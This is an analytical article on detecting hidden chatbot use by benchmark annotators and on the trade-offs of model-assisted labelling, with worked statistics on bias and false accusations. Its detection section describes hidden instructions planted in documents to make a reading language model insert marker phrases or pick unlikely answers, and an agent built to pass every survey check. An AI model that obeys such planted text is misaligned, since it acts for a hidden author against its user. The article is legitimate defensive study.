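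Blocking copy and paste makes a chatbot less convenient, but an annotator can still photograph the screen with a phone, and a multiple-choice answer needs no pasting. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin found that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model when pasting was disabled, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question. About 14% sent no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting. Blocking also removes one of the best signs of model use. Xu and Malkin therefore recommend leaving copy and paste enabled and recording it.

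Keystroke logs can provide concrete evidence, such as a 300-word answer from someone who pressed 20 keys, but they miss anyone who reads an answer on another device and types it in. Tab switching is a weaker signal because annotators also leave the page to look things up. Logs can also collect private information. Xu and Malkin recorded what participants typed and pasted, and told them so in advance. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* advises recording only patterns of input, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content.

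AI-text detectors have performed poorly on short answers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues gave the commercial detector GPTZero ten ChatGPT summaries, and it recognised only six. Their own classifier was 97% to 99% accurate in tests, but they had trained it for that one task. The training used human answers from before ChatGPT, which the builder of a new benchmark does not have. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that a service for disguising AI text made detectors ineffective. Human judges in that experiment correctly identified a text's authorship about 76% of the time.

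The ICML organisers used a more reliable trap. They hid text in each paper instructing any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance that a reviewer would use both by accident was below one in ten billion, and a person checked every case. Zhang and colleagues used a version that works for multiple-choice questions, with invisible text instructing a model to pick an unlikely option. A benchmark builder could put a few such decoy items among the real ones. But a model may ignore the instruction, and won't receive it if the annotator gives it a photograph of the screen.

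Supervised sessions are the strongest option because an annotator who works in a room with a supervisor, on a locked-down computer and without a phone, has little opportunity to consult a chatbot. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review of the evidence, also places supervised settings and those that verify identity at lower risk. But verifying identity doesn't by itself stop a real expert from using a chatbot. Remote screen recording is a compromise, but it can't show a second device.

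Annotators whom the organiser knows personally may not cost more than crowdworkers. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a labelling project on the word "they", crowdworkers initially cost $40.98 per 100 examples. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of the 41, mostly because of inattention, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Students recruited locally cost $68.75 per 100 and were more accurate (81% against 69%), though there were too few students for the difference to be statistically significant. Expert benchmarks are harder to supervise. Supervising all of ProfBench would have meant watching 38 professionals in eight countries for at least 800 hours.

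An organiser can interview annotators about a sample of their labels instead. If an annotator copied 20 of 100 labels and the organiser asks about 10 at random, the chance of including at least one copied label is 90%. If the annotator copied only 5, it is 42%. The interviewer still has to recognise the copied label, which may be hard because an honest annotator may have forgotten why they chose an answer weeks ago, while someone who copied from a chatbot may have read its explanation carefully.

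Requiring a written reason for each label lets reviewers check whether the reason fits the item, and a paragraph pasted from a model is easier to detect than a copied answer letter. But writing reasons is tedious and language models are good at it, so the requirement could tempt annotators who would otherwise have worked alone. The complaint about Scale AI's experts was that models had written their reasoning.

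Ordinary quality checks can favour people who break the rule. In the keystroke study, suspected chatbot users outperformed other participants by up to 1.5 standard deviations. An organiser who keeps only the annotators with the best scores on test questions may be selecting for chatbot use.

### False accusations

Even an accurate check can accuse many honest people when few people break the rule. Let b be the share of annotators who use a model, s the share of those users whom a check flags, and f the share of honest annotators whom it flags by mistake. The share of flagged annotators who are honest is:

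(1 − b)f / (bs + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a project has 1,000 annotators and the check catches 80% of those who use a model. The table uses the 2.4% false-positive rate that Zhang and colleagues measured in person, and a rate of 10% for a less careful check:

| Annotators who use a model | False-positive rate | Users flagged | Honest annotators flagged | Share of flagged annotators who are honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
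| 9% | 2.4% | 72 | 22 | 23% |
| 9% | 10% | 72 | 91 | 56% |
| 2% | 2.4% | 16 | 24 | 60% |
| 40% | 2.4% | 320 | 14 | 4% |

If 9% of annotators used a model, close to what the keystroke study found, almost a quarter of those flagged would be honest. The 2.4% false-positive rate is uncertain because it comes from 5 people out of 211, and the true rate could easily be between about 1% and 5%. A false-positive rate of 5% would raise the honest share of flagged annotators to 39%.

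Checking every item increases the chance of wrongly flagging an honest annotator. If a check wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and its mistakes are independent, someone who labels 100 items without help has a 63% chance of at least one flag. An organiser can require several flags before acting, but will then miss people who use a model only occasionally. The ICML organisers deleted every review they caught, but removed a reviewer from the pool only if more than half of that person's reviews were affected. A single violation could still bring a severe penalty, because they also rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule.

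A crowdworker falsely accused of using a model can lose future work as well as a payment. Researchers often recruit only people with high approval rates. Xu and Malkin required more than 98%, so a worker with two rejections in 100 tasks would not qualify. False accusations may also be more common against non-native English speakers. Weixin Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that seven text detectors wrongly marked an average of 61% of this group's essays as AI-written. An annotator from this group who used a model only to correct grammar would break a strict ban without necessarily changing any label.

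An organiser can leave a doubtful label out of a benchmark on fairly weak evidence, because the main cost is replacing it, but withholding an annotator's pay requires much stronger evidence. Xu and Malkin paid everyone, including anyone they suspected of using a model. Fair pay and realistic time limits would also reduce the temptation to use one, although there is little direct evidence of how much.

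One objection to hidden traps is that they deceive the people they test. The Transmitter (2026) quotes a researcher who calls them a "poor mechanism" that leaves the bigger problems of peer review unsolved. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, defends them as workable and says that researchers overwhelmingly supported the effort. An organiser can avoid most of the deception by telling annotators beforehand that checks exist, without describing them.

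### What a benchmark can claim

Unlike pre-labelling, private chatbot use leaves the organiser with no record of which models helped with which items, so the organiser can't exclude those models from the ranking. High agreement between two annotators may mean that they asked the same chatbot. Annotators may also have sent some test items to a provider under consumer terms.

Undisclosed use may distort scores no more than pre-labelling does. It may affect a tenth of the labels, while pre-labelling affects all of them, and annotators who choose their own chatbots won't all copy the same errors. But even a small share of copied labels can change the ranking when models' scores are close. In the earlier worked example, model A scored 71% and the more accurate model B scored 74% against unaided labels that were 85% correct. If 9% of those labels were copies of A's answers, B would lose its lead,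 scoring 73.5% to A's 73.6%.

Labels from a majority of three annotators would be more robust to copying but still affected by it, because one copied vote decides the label whenever the two honest annotators disagree. With the same assumptions, B would lead by 3.5 points if nobody copied and by 0.9 points if each annotator copied 9% of the time.

Benchmark builders who can't show that annotators avoided language models can still prove that they told them to, by publishing the instructions. Few remote projects have the evidence to claim that no language model influenced the labels. A useful description would state how annotators worked and were paid, what checks the organiser ran, how many people or items those checks flagged, and what happened to the affected labels. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* proposes a minimum reporting checklist for online studies,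 and Xu and Malkin want reviewers to press authors for such details.

Velutharambath and colleagues also recommend comparing results before and after removing suspicious data. A benchmark builder can do this by ranking the models once on all items and once without the flagged ones. If the order changes, the builder shouldn't present the ranking as settled. If it stays the same, the flagged labels probably weren't responsible for the ranking, but the builder still can't tell whether copying that the checks missed affected it.

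Publishing the checks in detail can help the next group of annotators evade them. Zhang and colleagues gave an expert full knowledge of their tests, and the resulting agent passed every test the expert tried to beat. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and participants earned $1, so using it would have lost money. An annotator who only wants help with a few labels doesn't need such an agent, and only has to know that the organiser is logging pasted text. A builder can reduce this problem by publishing the details only after collecting the labels, and by using different checks for the next project.

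## The case for assistance: time, money and accuracy

If annotators might secretly consult a chatbot, it may be better for a benchmark's builder to give them a model openly. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, suggest that open assistance could reduce secret use, although they didn't test this. Their experiment mainly supports the more familiar argument that expert time is expensive and a model can save some of it. Defenders of assistance also point out that a model can catch mistakes people make.

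### Suggested errors in translations

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares translation systems every year. In one of its procedures, annotators highlight each error in a translation, mark it as minor or major, and then score the translation from 0 to 100. Zouhar and colleagues had GPT-4 highlight likely errors first. Professional translators could then delete, move or add highlights before choosing a score. The translators judged 13 German translations of each of 207 English passages, 12 from machines and one from a person.

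With GPT-4's assistance, time per highlighted error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but time per passage fell only from 58 seconds to 52, or about 10%. The reductions differ because assisted annotators ended up with 1.63 highlighted errors per passage, compared with 0.45 for unaided annotators, and GPT-4 had supplied most of the extra highlights. Assistance therefore gives a benchmark builder who needs a detailed list of errors far more for the money, but it saves only about a tenth of the time if the builder just needs a score for each passage.

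Assistance does not seem to have lowered quality, since the assisted and unaided rankings of the systems were about equally close to that of an earlier, more detailed professional evaluation. About 2,000 assisted annotations also gave as stable a ranking as 2,500 unaided ones. Stability is weaker evidence of quality than closeness to another evaluation, because a shared bias would also be stable, and GPT-4's highlights alone gave a very stable ranking.

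Many of the extra highlights may well be real errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators checked output that WMT annotators had already marked. The WMT annotators' highlights covered only 21% of the errors the skilled translators found, while two automatic systems covered 33% to 44%.

Zouhar and colleagues looked for automation bias in three ways:

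- They counted edits over time. If annotators had gradually stopped checking, they would have made fewer edits towards the end, but the number stayed the same.
- They planted nonsense in some translations and left it unhighlighted, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never". Assisted annotators highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time and unaided ones 56%. However, assisted annotators gave the damaged version a lower score than the original less often (76% against 86%).
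- They compared behaviour before and after such a passage. Annotators accepted 84% of suggestions in the document just before it and 73% in the document just after it, so they seem to have noticed GPT-4's failure and become more careful.

These tests show that the annotators were paying attention, but they are weaker evidence about anchoring. Stray words about squirrels are easier to notice than a debatable choice of tense. Annotators would also make a steady number of edits if the suggestions influenced them equally throughout. None of the tests included a false highlight to see whether annotators would remove it.

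In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) planted false error highlights, which marked random words as major mistakes. Professional translators at Google reviewed existing highlights without knowing whether a person or a program had made them. On average, they left 13% of the false highlights unchanged in Chinese-to-English translations and 25% in English-to-German ones. The medians were 9% and 14%, respectively, but one translator kept 79%. Translators would probably keep false highlights more often if they were plausible.

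Riley and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that pre-labelling can improve labels. They compared the labels with highlights that people had made and the same or other people had reviewed, so no program had influenced the standard. Translators who started from a program's highlights came closer to this standard than those who started from nothing, and took 12% less time for Chinese to English and 2% less for English to German. Reviewing human highlights improved quality too, so part of the improvement may come simply from looking at a translation that has already been checked. But a human first pass costs much more than a program's.

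### Why highlighting errors before scoring may help

In Zouhar and colleagues' design, GPT-4 suggests errors but not a score, so annotators have to decide for themselves how much the errors matter. An annotator can leave a trivial highlight in place and still give the translation 95. Pointing to evidence in this way leaves more of the judgement to the person than suggesting a verdict would.

The highlights can still influence the score. Assisted annotators gave an average of 76.7, compared with 81.8 without help. An equal drop for every system wouldn't change the ranking, but GPT-4 might miss errors in its own translations, so their scores would drop less. A GPT-4 translation system ranked first both on GPT-4's own highlights and with the assisted annotators. Zouhar and colleagues treat this as a sign of bias, although the system may have been the best, and suggest taking highlights from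 two different models. They also advise against using the method to evaluate automatic scoring programs. The labels would favour the program that supplied the highlights, as they would in a benchmark that ranks LLM judges.

Zouhar and colleagues found that scoring some passages without human review would save more. GPT-4 found no errors in 24% of the passages, and annotators added none in almost 90% of these. Giving all of these passages a perfect score would have cut the annotation work by nearly a quarter and changed the order of only one pair of systems. However, the annotators had first seen that GPT-4 marked no errors in these passages, so unaided annotators might have found more.

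WMT doesn't seem to have made suggested highlights standard. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a new annotation tool that offers them as an option. WMT (2026) uses this tool, but its description of this year's annotation mentions only that people see several translations side by side, not that they see suggestions. But according to another WMT (2026) task description, this year's reference translations are machine output that people have edited or that a program has selected and reviewed. Like other post-edited references, these could favour related systems in automatic scoring.

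### School improvement plans

Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, adapted the design of Choi and colleagues' experiment with policy experts. Six analysts identified topics in 23 plans that school principals had written about their goals. Some worked unaided, some saw a language model's topics, and some saw the topics with a warning about anchoring.

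The abstract reports that the model increases efficiency and lowers costs, but the time data support this only for the model working alone:

| Condition | Change in time per plan, from 384 seconds unaided | Agreement with the model in a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | – | 55% |
| Suggestions | −2 seconds (p = 0.99) | 73% |
| Suggestions and a warning | −126 seconds (p = 0.34) | 71% |
| Model alone | −383 seconds (p = 0.015) | – |

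The experiment had only two analysts in each group, so its results are consistent with suggestions saving or adding about four minutes per plan. In the second stage, every analyst worked under all three conditions. They were fastest with suggestions and a warning, at 90 words a minute, compared with 74 unaided and 71 with suggestions alone. But the condition with a warning came last, so practice could explain the difference.

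The warning barely reduced agreement with the model. Akter and colleagues found no significant difference in how often analysts assigned each topic overall, so the suggestions may have affected which paragraphs got each topic more than how many did. This might not matter to readers who need only the totals, but a benchmark scores each item separately.

Akter and colleagues put the cost of human work at about $48 per document per analyst, compared with a fraction of a cent for a model to process 100 tokens (pieces of words). The $48 comes from research on removing personal details from medical records, and it doesn't fit their own task. At 384 seconds per plan, it would mean paying analysts $450 an hour. The conclusion that people cost far more than models still holds, but the saving depends on how much human time a model replaces.

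### Why savings vary

Suppose an annotator spends R minutes reading an item and D minutes deciding on a label and recording it. With a suggestion, the annotator still has to read the item, then spends c minutes checking the suggestion and has to redo the work on a share e of the items. The average saving per item is:

saving = (1 − e)D − c

If reading a contract takes nine minutes and choosing a label takes one, even a suggestion that needs no checking saves only 10% of the time. If someone spends two hours reading and eight hours writing a rubric, a draft that takes an hour to check and needs a fifth of the writing redone saves 5.4 of the ten hours. A draft could save the most time on tasks like ProfBench's, which take 10 to 20 hours each. But a draft saves the most time when it supplies most of the content, and that is also when it most influences the answer key.

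Measured time savings vary widely. Choi and colleagues' experts more than doubled their average speed and the video annotators saved 23%, but Schroeder and colleagues' experiment showed no saving. If help cuts the time by 60% on a task that is mostly reading, the benchmark's builder should suspect that annotators are saving time by approving suggestions without reading the items properly.

Annotation can also be made faster without a model's help. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) had professional translators judge three translations of the same text side by side, with no suggestions from a model. Time per translated passage fell 31%, from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and annotators agreed with each other more. They saved time by reading the original once for several translations. The saving was about three times the 10% per passage that GPT-4's highlights saved in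 the earlier experiment.

The largest savings come from replacing annotators. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) reports an automatic translation evaluator that finds errors about as well as experts at roughly a twentieth of the cost. But Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, found both people and models unreliable in most settings. Models sometimes agreed with people as well as people agreed with one another, but that agreement was often low. The models were particularly poor at finding minor errors, which are the ones that separate the best systems.

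### What a fixed budget buys

A benchmark builder who has $30,000 and pays experts $100 an hour can buy 600 unaided labels if each takes half an hour. If assistance halves the time per label, the same budget buys 1,200, ignoring the small cost of running the model. Halving the time is optimistic for most tasks, but this assumption avoids understating the benefit of assistance.

The models are those of the earlier worked example: A, the assisting model, and D are each right on 80% of yes-or-no items and B on 84%, with independent errors. Unaided labels are again 85% accurate. Assisted annotators reject 5% of A's right suggestions and keep either 40% or 10% of its wrong ones. B is the best model, and the table shows how likely it is to score higher than each of the others:

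| Labels | Number | Label accuracy | Chance that B beats A | Chance that B beats D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 600 | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Assisted, 40% of wrong suggestions kept | 1,200 | 88% | almost 0% | 97% |
| Assisted, 10% of wrong suggestions kept | 1,200 | 94% | 89% | 99% |

Assistance helps in comparing B with D, neither of which resembles A, because the labels are more accurate and there are twice as many. Even if the saving were only 24%, which would pay for 789 labels, the chance of ranking B and D correctly would be 94%.

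The comparison with A is different because, as in the earlier example, more labels reduce only random error. The expected squared error of a measured gap between two models is:

bias² + s²/n

Here s is the standard deviation of the per-item difference in points, and n is the number of items. Doubling n reduces the random error in B's lead from about 2.2 points to 1.6. But if annotators keep 40% of A's wrong suggestions, A still leads by 8 points when it should trail by 4, a bias of 12 points that doesn't depend on n.

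If annotators keep only 10% of A's wrong suggestions, B is about as likely to beat A as it was with half as many unaided labels. This probably overstates the benefit of assistance, since annotators who check carefully enough to catch 90% of wrong suggestions are unlikely to work twice as fast. A builder who wants to compare other models with A would gain little or nothing by spending the money on assisted labels.

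### Mistakes in human answer keys

The accuracy argument starts with the number of errors in established benchmarks. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects that developers have used for years to compare language models. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues had people re-annotate 100 questions from each subject, creating MMLU-Redux, and estimated that 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error. They found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. Because people checked a sample from every subject, the estimate doesn't depend on using a model to flag questions that might be wrong.

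Errors also spread because, as Land and Bikel point out, benchmark builders often reuse older datasets and copy their labels unchanged. A mistake can therefore remain in use long after the annotators finish their work.

Recent audits have found larger problems in expert-level benchmarks. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six collections of physics questions. They sorted the answers marked wrong into genuine mistakes by the model, mistakes by the program that graded it, and faults in the question or reference answer. These are the average scores over four attempts, before and after the audit, for four of the collections:

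| Collection | Questions | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 78.3% → 87.8% | 86.5% → 90.9% |

CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, is the clearest case. The physicists repaired 29 of its 50 questions and removed one. With the grading method unchanged, all three models' scores rose by 26 to 32 points, and their ranking stayed the same. Experts had written the questions, so expertise alone had not prevented faults in more than half of them.

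In other collections, wrong labels explain less of the rise. PHYBench's grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, an equal value written differently, and unaided labelling didn't cause that error. On CritPt, a collection of research-level questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 32.3% to 87.5%. Most of that rise came from changes in evaluation, since the model already scored 82.6% under the new procedure before the physicists had repaired any questions.

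Better labels can also improve the programs trained on them. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) had current models relabel an old training collection for the task of choosing a word's dictionary sense, such as whether "bank" means a riverside or an institution. They then retrained three older programs on the new labels, leaving the programs themselves unchanged. All three gained several points on test sets that weren't relabelled. This is good evidence that the models' labels were better than the human labels they replaced, because the test labels came from a separate source.

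### The ceiling on a good model's score

Label errors also cap the score of a model that is better than the annotators. A perfect model scores only L, the share of correct labels, and another model can exceed that ceiling only by repeating the key's errors. If it repeats them on a share J of the items, then:

score ≤ L + J

If 6.5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, a model that scores 95% must match wrong labels on at least 1.5% of the items. When models score near the maximum, a less accurate model can therefore score higher than a more accurate one.

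According to Philippov and colleagues, the best published programs in word-sense research scored between about 79% and 83% for years, while researchers took the labels as correct and looked for better programs. After two rounds of corrections to a standard test set, the best current model scores 95.6%, and the scores of the three leading families of models are too close to separate. Not all of the increase comes from the corrected labels, because the models have also improved.

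The ceiling that label errors put on benchmark scores doesn't by itself justify pre-labelling. If pre-labelling made the labels more accurate, it would raise the ceiling for every model, but it would raise it most for the assisting model, because the labels that remained wrong would often match that model's answers.

### Whether models make fewer mistakes than experts

The leading models may already make fewer mistakes on questions with a definite answer than the people who write the answer keys. Ansari and colleagues' physicists reviewed 152 disputed cases in three collections drawn from public sources and found only four genuine errors by GPT-5.6-Sol.

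The case for assistance is less clear for specialist judgement. Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, gave several models the guidelines that experts had used to label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. On average, four models without extended reasoning matched the experts' labels only 64% to 69% of the time. These models are now old, and some of the experts' labels may be wrong. Still, many disagreements of this kind are about how to apply a guideline, and a model that is excellent at physics won't necessarily apply a guideline as intended.

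Agreement among several models doesn't prove that their answer is right either. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, flagged questions on which at least half of the models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. An automated check against published sources supported the key in 65% of the cases it examined and found a wrong label in 24%. A builder who had adopted the majority's answer would have introduced more errors than they removed.

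When labels record preferences, even the number of errors found depends on which model is used to check them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited a dataset in which people had chosen the better of two chatbot answers. Gemini flagged 191 of the human choices as wrong. At least two of the three models used flagged 118 of these, and all three flagged only 38. Some of the other 153 may be choices on which reasonable people would differ.

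### Correcting only the disputed labels

Experts can't recheck every item in a large benchmark, so auditors usually start with items where models' answers differ from the label. Philippov and colleagues used a panel of models to flag suspicious labels, which three lexicographers then reviewed independently. The team changed a label only if two of the three agreed. It changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. To make "platinum" versions of older benchmarks, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues likewise had people inspect the questions that models got wrong.

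Reviewing only the flagged items is efficient, but it can leave many errors in place. Land and Bikel found that 81% of the items their method flagged were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. At those rates, if the method flagged 50 items out of 1,000, about 40 of them would be mislabelled or subjective, and so would about 28 of the other 950. Model judges also miss errors in the items they do examine. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, they missed about a third of the wrong image labels that a person found.

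The errors that remain aren't a random sample. If auditors check only the labels that model X disputes, they never see a wrong label that X agrees with. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no items, 50 of them with wrong labels, and that models X and Y are each right on 90%, with errors independent of each other and of the labels. X agrees with five of the wrong labels and disputes the other 45. It also disputes 95 correct labels, because it is wrong about those items:

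| Answer key | Correct labels | X's score | Y's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the audit | 95.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| After auditors judge every disputed label correctly | 99.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% |
| After auditors wrongly side with X on 20% of the correct labels it disputes | 97.6% | 92.4% | 88.1% |

A faultless audit makes the answer key much more accurate and gives X an undeserved lead of only 0.9 points. Most builders should accept that trade-off. But if the auditors see X's answer and sometimes follow it when the original label was right, that lead grows to 4.3 points, although the key is still more accurate than before the audit. The cybersecurity audit suggests that this is a real risk, because most of the labels its models disputed were correct.

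Ansari and colleagues' audit was selective in this way for four of the six collections. To save work, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. On HLE-Physics, GPT-5.6-Sol earned the equivalent of 96 correct answers on 202 questions before the audit and 91 on 116 afterwards. Its score rose by 31 percentage points because the audit had removed many questions it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each lost the equivalent of seven or eight correct answers, compared with four for GPT-5.6-Sol.

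GPT-5.6-Sol also moved from last to first on PHYBench and from second to first on UGPhysics. Selective review may explain part of this, but not all of it, because PHYBench's grading program had been rejecting correct answers. GPT-5.6-Sol also had the largest gain on CritPt, where the physicists didn't limit their review to that model's failures. The corrected scores are strong evidence that the original benchmarks understated models' physics ability, but weaker evidence about which model is best.

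### Tests, proofs and outcomes

Some benchmarks can check answers without relying on human or model judgment. A programming benchmark can run the code, a proof checker can confirm each step of a formal proof, and a forecasting benchmark can use the outcome of the event. It then doesn't matter whether a person or a model proposed the answer, because neither decides whether it is right.

People or models still have to decide what to check, and tests may cover too little. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites work that found incorrect software fixes that passed the tests in SWE-Bench, a widely used programming benchmark. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), average scores rose by about 13 points on DABstep, a test of data analysis, and by several points on versions of SWE-Bench after tasks flagged by an automated audit were removed.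 Removing difficult tasks would also raise scores, so the increase alone doesn't prove that the tasks were faulty. A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement matches the intended question, and labels for a forecasting benchmark may take months to become available.

These methods also cover only part of what benchmarks now measure. A consultant's report can't be run like code to see whether it meets the client's needs, so a benchmark like ProfBench has to rely on someone's judgement of what a good report contains.

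## Ways to use models and keep the human labels independent

When a benchmark depends on people's judgement, its builders can use a model without showing its answer to every annotator. They can control when annotators see the answer, how many see it, and how it enters the final scores. In general, the more human labels a design keeps independent, the less work it saves.

### Label first, reveal later

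In the safest design, used in *RITE*, annotators record a label before they see the model's. The benchmark builder then compares the two and sends disagreements back for a second look, so the model's label can still help catch something an annotator overlooked.

Reconsidering the labels that a model disagrees with improves accuracy but saves no time. If 1,000 items take five minutes each, the model disagrees with 20% of the labels, and each disagreement takes three minutes to reconsider, the work rises from 83 hours to 93. The extra 10 hours still cost far less than paying a second annotator to label everything.

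The builder should store both the first label and the final one. Suppose annotators reconsider 200 disagreements and switch to the model's answer in 120. With both labels stored, an outside expert can judge whether a sample of those switches were improvements, without knowing which label came first. Without the first labels, nobody can tell corrected mistakes from cases of giving in to the model. Agreement statistics also have their usual meaning only for the first labels. It is also worth ranking the models on both sets, because a review limited to disagreements leaves in place the errors that people and the model share.

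An annotator who sees the model's answer after every item may learn to anticipate its answers. Showing the answers only after a whole batch has been labeled avoids this.

*WhoSaidIt*, from the language-learning company Duolingo, is a dataset of short texts in eleven languages, labelled for nine attributes that a text may reveal about its speaker. For instance, "My wife is smart" implies that the speaker is an adult. One trained annotator per language labelled the texts without seeing any model output. A senior expert then checked a random sample and some of the cases in which a model disagreed with the annotator, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The model could therefore still influence the final labels by affecting which ones were checked.

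The researchers also had older labels for the same texts, which people had produced in routine work. Judged against the new labels, these people had seldom assigned an attribute wrongly (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes) but had often missed one (recall was often only about 0.5). In one case they had overlooked the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign of a vegetarian speaker, which a model had detected. The recall figures make the old labels look worse than they were, because the researchers had deliberately collected texts on which a model disagreed with the old labels. The rules had also changed since the old labels were made. For example, the definition of an adult speaker had grown to include professional and financial matters.

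The annotators made their first labels unaided, but models influenced the dataset in other ways. GPT-4o summarised patterns in sample sentences, and experts turned its summaries into labelling rules. The researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predictions to choose which texts went to the annotators, with about two texts where Claude disagreed with the old label for every one where it agreed. They then ranked four models, and Claude came first on five of the nine attributes. The selection could have raised or lowered Claude's scores. When Claude contradicted an old label, either Claude was wrong, so the text was hard for it, or the label was wrong, and the new annotator would probably agree with Claude. The researchers advise readers to keep this in mind when reading Claude's scores.

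### A random share of unaided labels

A builder who can't afford unaided labels for every item can still get them for some. Before labelling starts, the builder picks a random share of the items, perhaps one in five, and gives them to annotators who never see the model's suggestions. If the builder instead picks the easy items, or the ones from the first week, a difference between the two sets of labels may have nothing to do with the model. The builder should also assign the annotators to the two groups at random.

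The most useful comparison is between models' scores on the assisted labels and on the unaided ones. Suppose the assisting model scores 9 points higher on the assisted labels, and an unrelated model scores 3 points higher. The 3 points may come from better labels, which raise any good model's score. The other 6 are a reasonable estimate of the advantage the assisting model gets from its own suggestions.

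A small sample can show only large shifts in a model's score. With 200 unaided and 800 assisted items, and scores of around 75%, the shift has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A shift of 9 points would stand out, but a shift of 3 could easily be chance. Having different people label the same 200 items with and without suggestions gives a more precise estimate. If the items are yes-or-no questions and the two sets of labels differ on 12% of them, the standard error falls to about 2.4 points.

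A builder can't skip this step by borrowing an estimate from another project. Schroeder and colleagues found large shifts among crowdworkers, but they point out that crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence. They suggest that specialists, or people with ties to the community the data describes, might respond differently. Even the four policy experts in Choi and colleagues' study differed a lot from one another.

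### Excluding the assisting model, or using several

Some benchmark builders accept model-assisted labels for every item and try to keep the ranking fair by other means. The simplest is to leave out the assisting model. Excluding related models as well removes more of the bias, but company names don't reliably identify them, and the list of exclusions grows whenever the company releases a new version. The excluded models may also be the ones readers most want to see ranked.

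A milder version is to choose a reference model that had no part in making the data. When the researchers behind *WhoSaidIt* released part of it, they published scores for GPT-4.1, partly because it hadn't helped to select the texts. (Anthropic had also retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet by then.)

Another option is to use several models and pick one at random to supply the suggestion for each item. If a model gains 9 points on its rivals when it supplies all the suggestions, it should gain about 3 when it supplies a third of them. Three models that each supply a third then have no advantage over one another, but all three still have one over a fourth model that supplied none. That advantage will be somewhat larger than 3 points, because each of the three also benefits from errors it shares with the other two.

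*DarkBench* (2025), which tests chatbots for manipulative behaviour, checks whether models favour their own family when labelling. Its labels come entirely from models, but the check would also work for labels that models suggest to people. It used three models from different companies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and compared how each rated its own family with how the other two rated it. If one model rates its own family 10 points above the rest and the other two rate that family 7 points above the rest, the 3-point difference looks like favouritism. The check can't detect a bias that all three models share, such as a liking for the same style, so finding no favouritism shows that the models are about equally biased, not that their labels are right.

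### Correcting a model's verdicts with a human sample

Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the human and model labels apart. A model judges everything, people independently judge a random sample, and the builder uses the sample to correct the model's average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out the calculation for LLM judges:

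corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (people's average − judge's average on the sample)

Suppose an LLM judge passes 78% of 10,000 answers from one model. On another 500 answers, drawn at random from the same pool, both people and the judge give verdicts:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| People fail | 55 | 95 | 150 |
| Total | 385 | 115 | 500 |

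People pass 70% of the sample and the judge passes 77%, so the judge's pass rate is 7 points too high. Subtracting those 7 points from the uncorrected score of 78% gives a corrected score of 71%.

The precision of this estimate depends mostly on how often people and the judge disagree. If p is the judge's pass rate on the N answers in the large set, d is the share of the n sampled answers on which people and the judge disagree, and g is the gap between their averages, then:

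standard error = √( p(1 − p)/N + (d − g²)/n )

The judge and the human labels disagree on 75 of the 500 answers, or 15%, which gives the corrected estimate a standard error of about 1.75 points. The 500 human labels alone would give an estimate of 70% with a standard error of 2.05 points. Matching the corrected estimate's precision without the judge would take about 680 human labels.

The method fails if people see the judge's verdicts before labeling. Suppose half of the disagreements vanish because people go along with the judge, in the same proportion for answers it passed and answers it failed. People would then appear to pass 73.5% of the sample, and the corrected score would be 78 + (73.5 − 77) = 74.5%. With fewer disagreements, the calculated standard error would be only about 1.3 points, so the builder would be more confident in a wrong score. The 95% confidence interval would run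 from about 72% to 77%, which excludes the 71% that the unaided labels gave.

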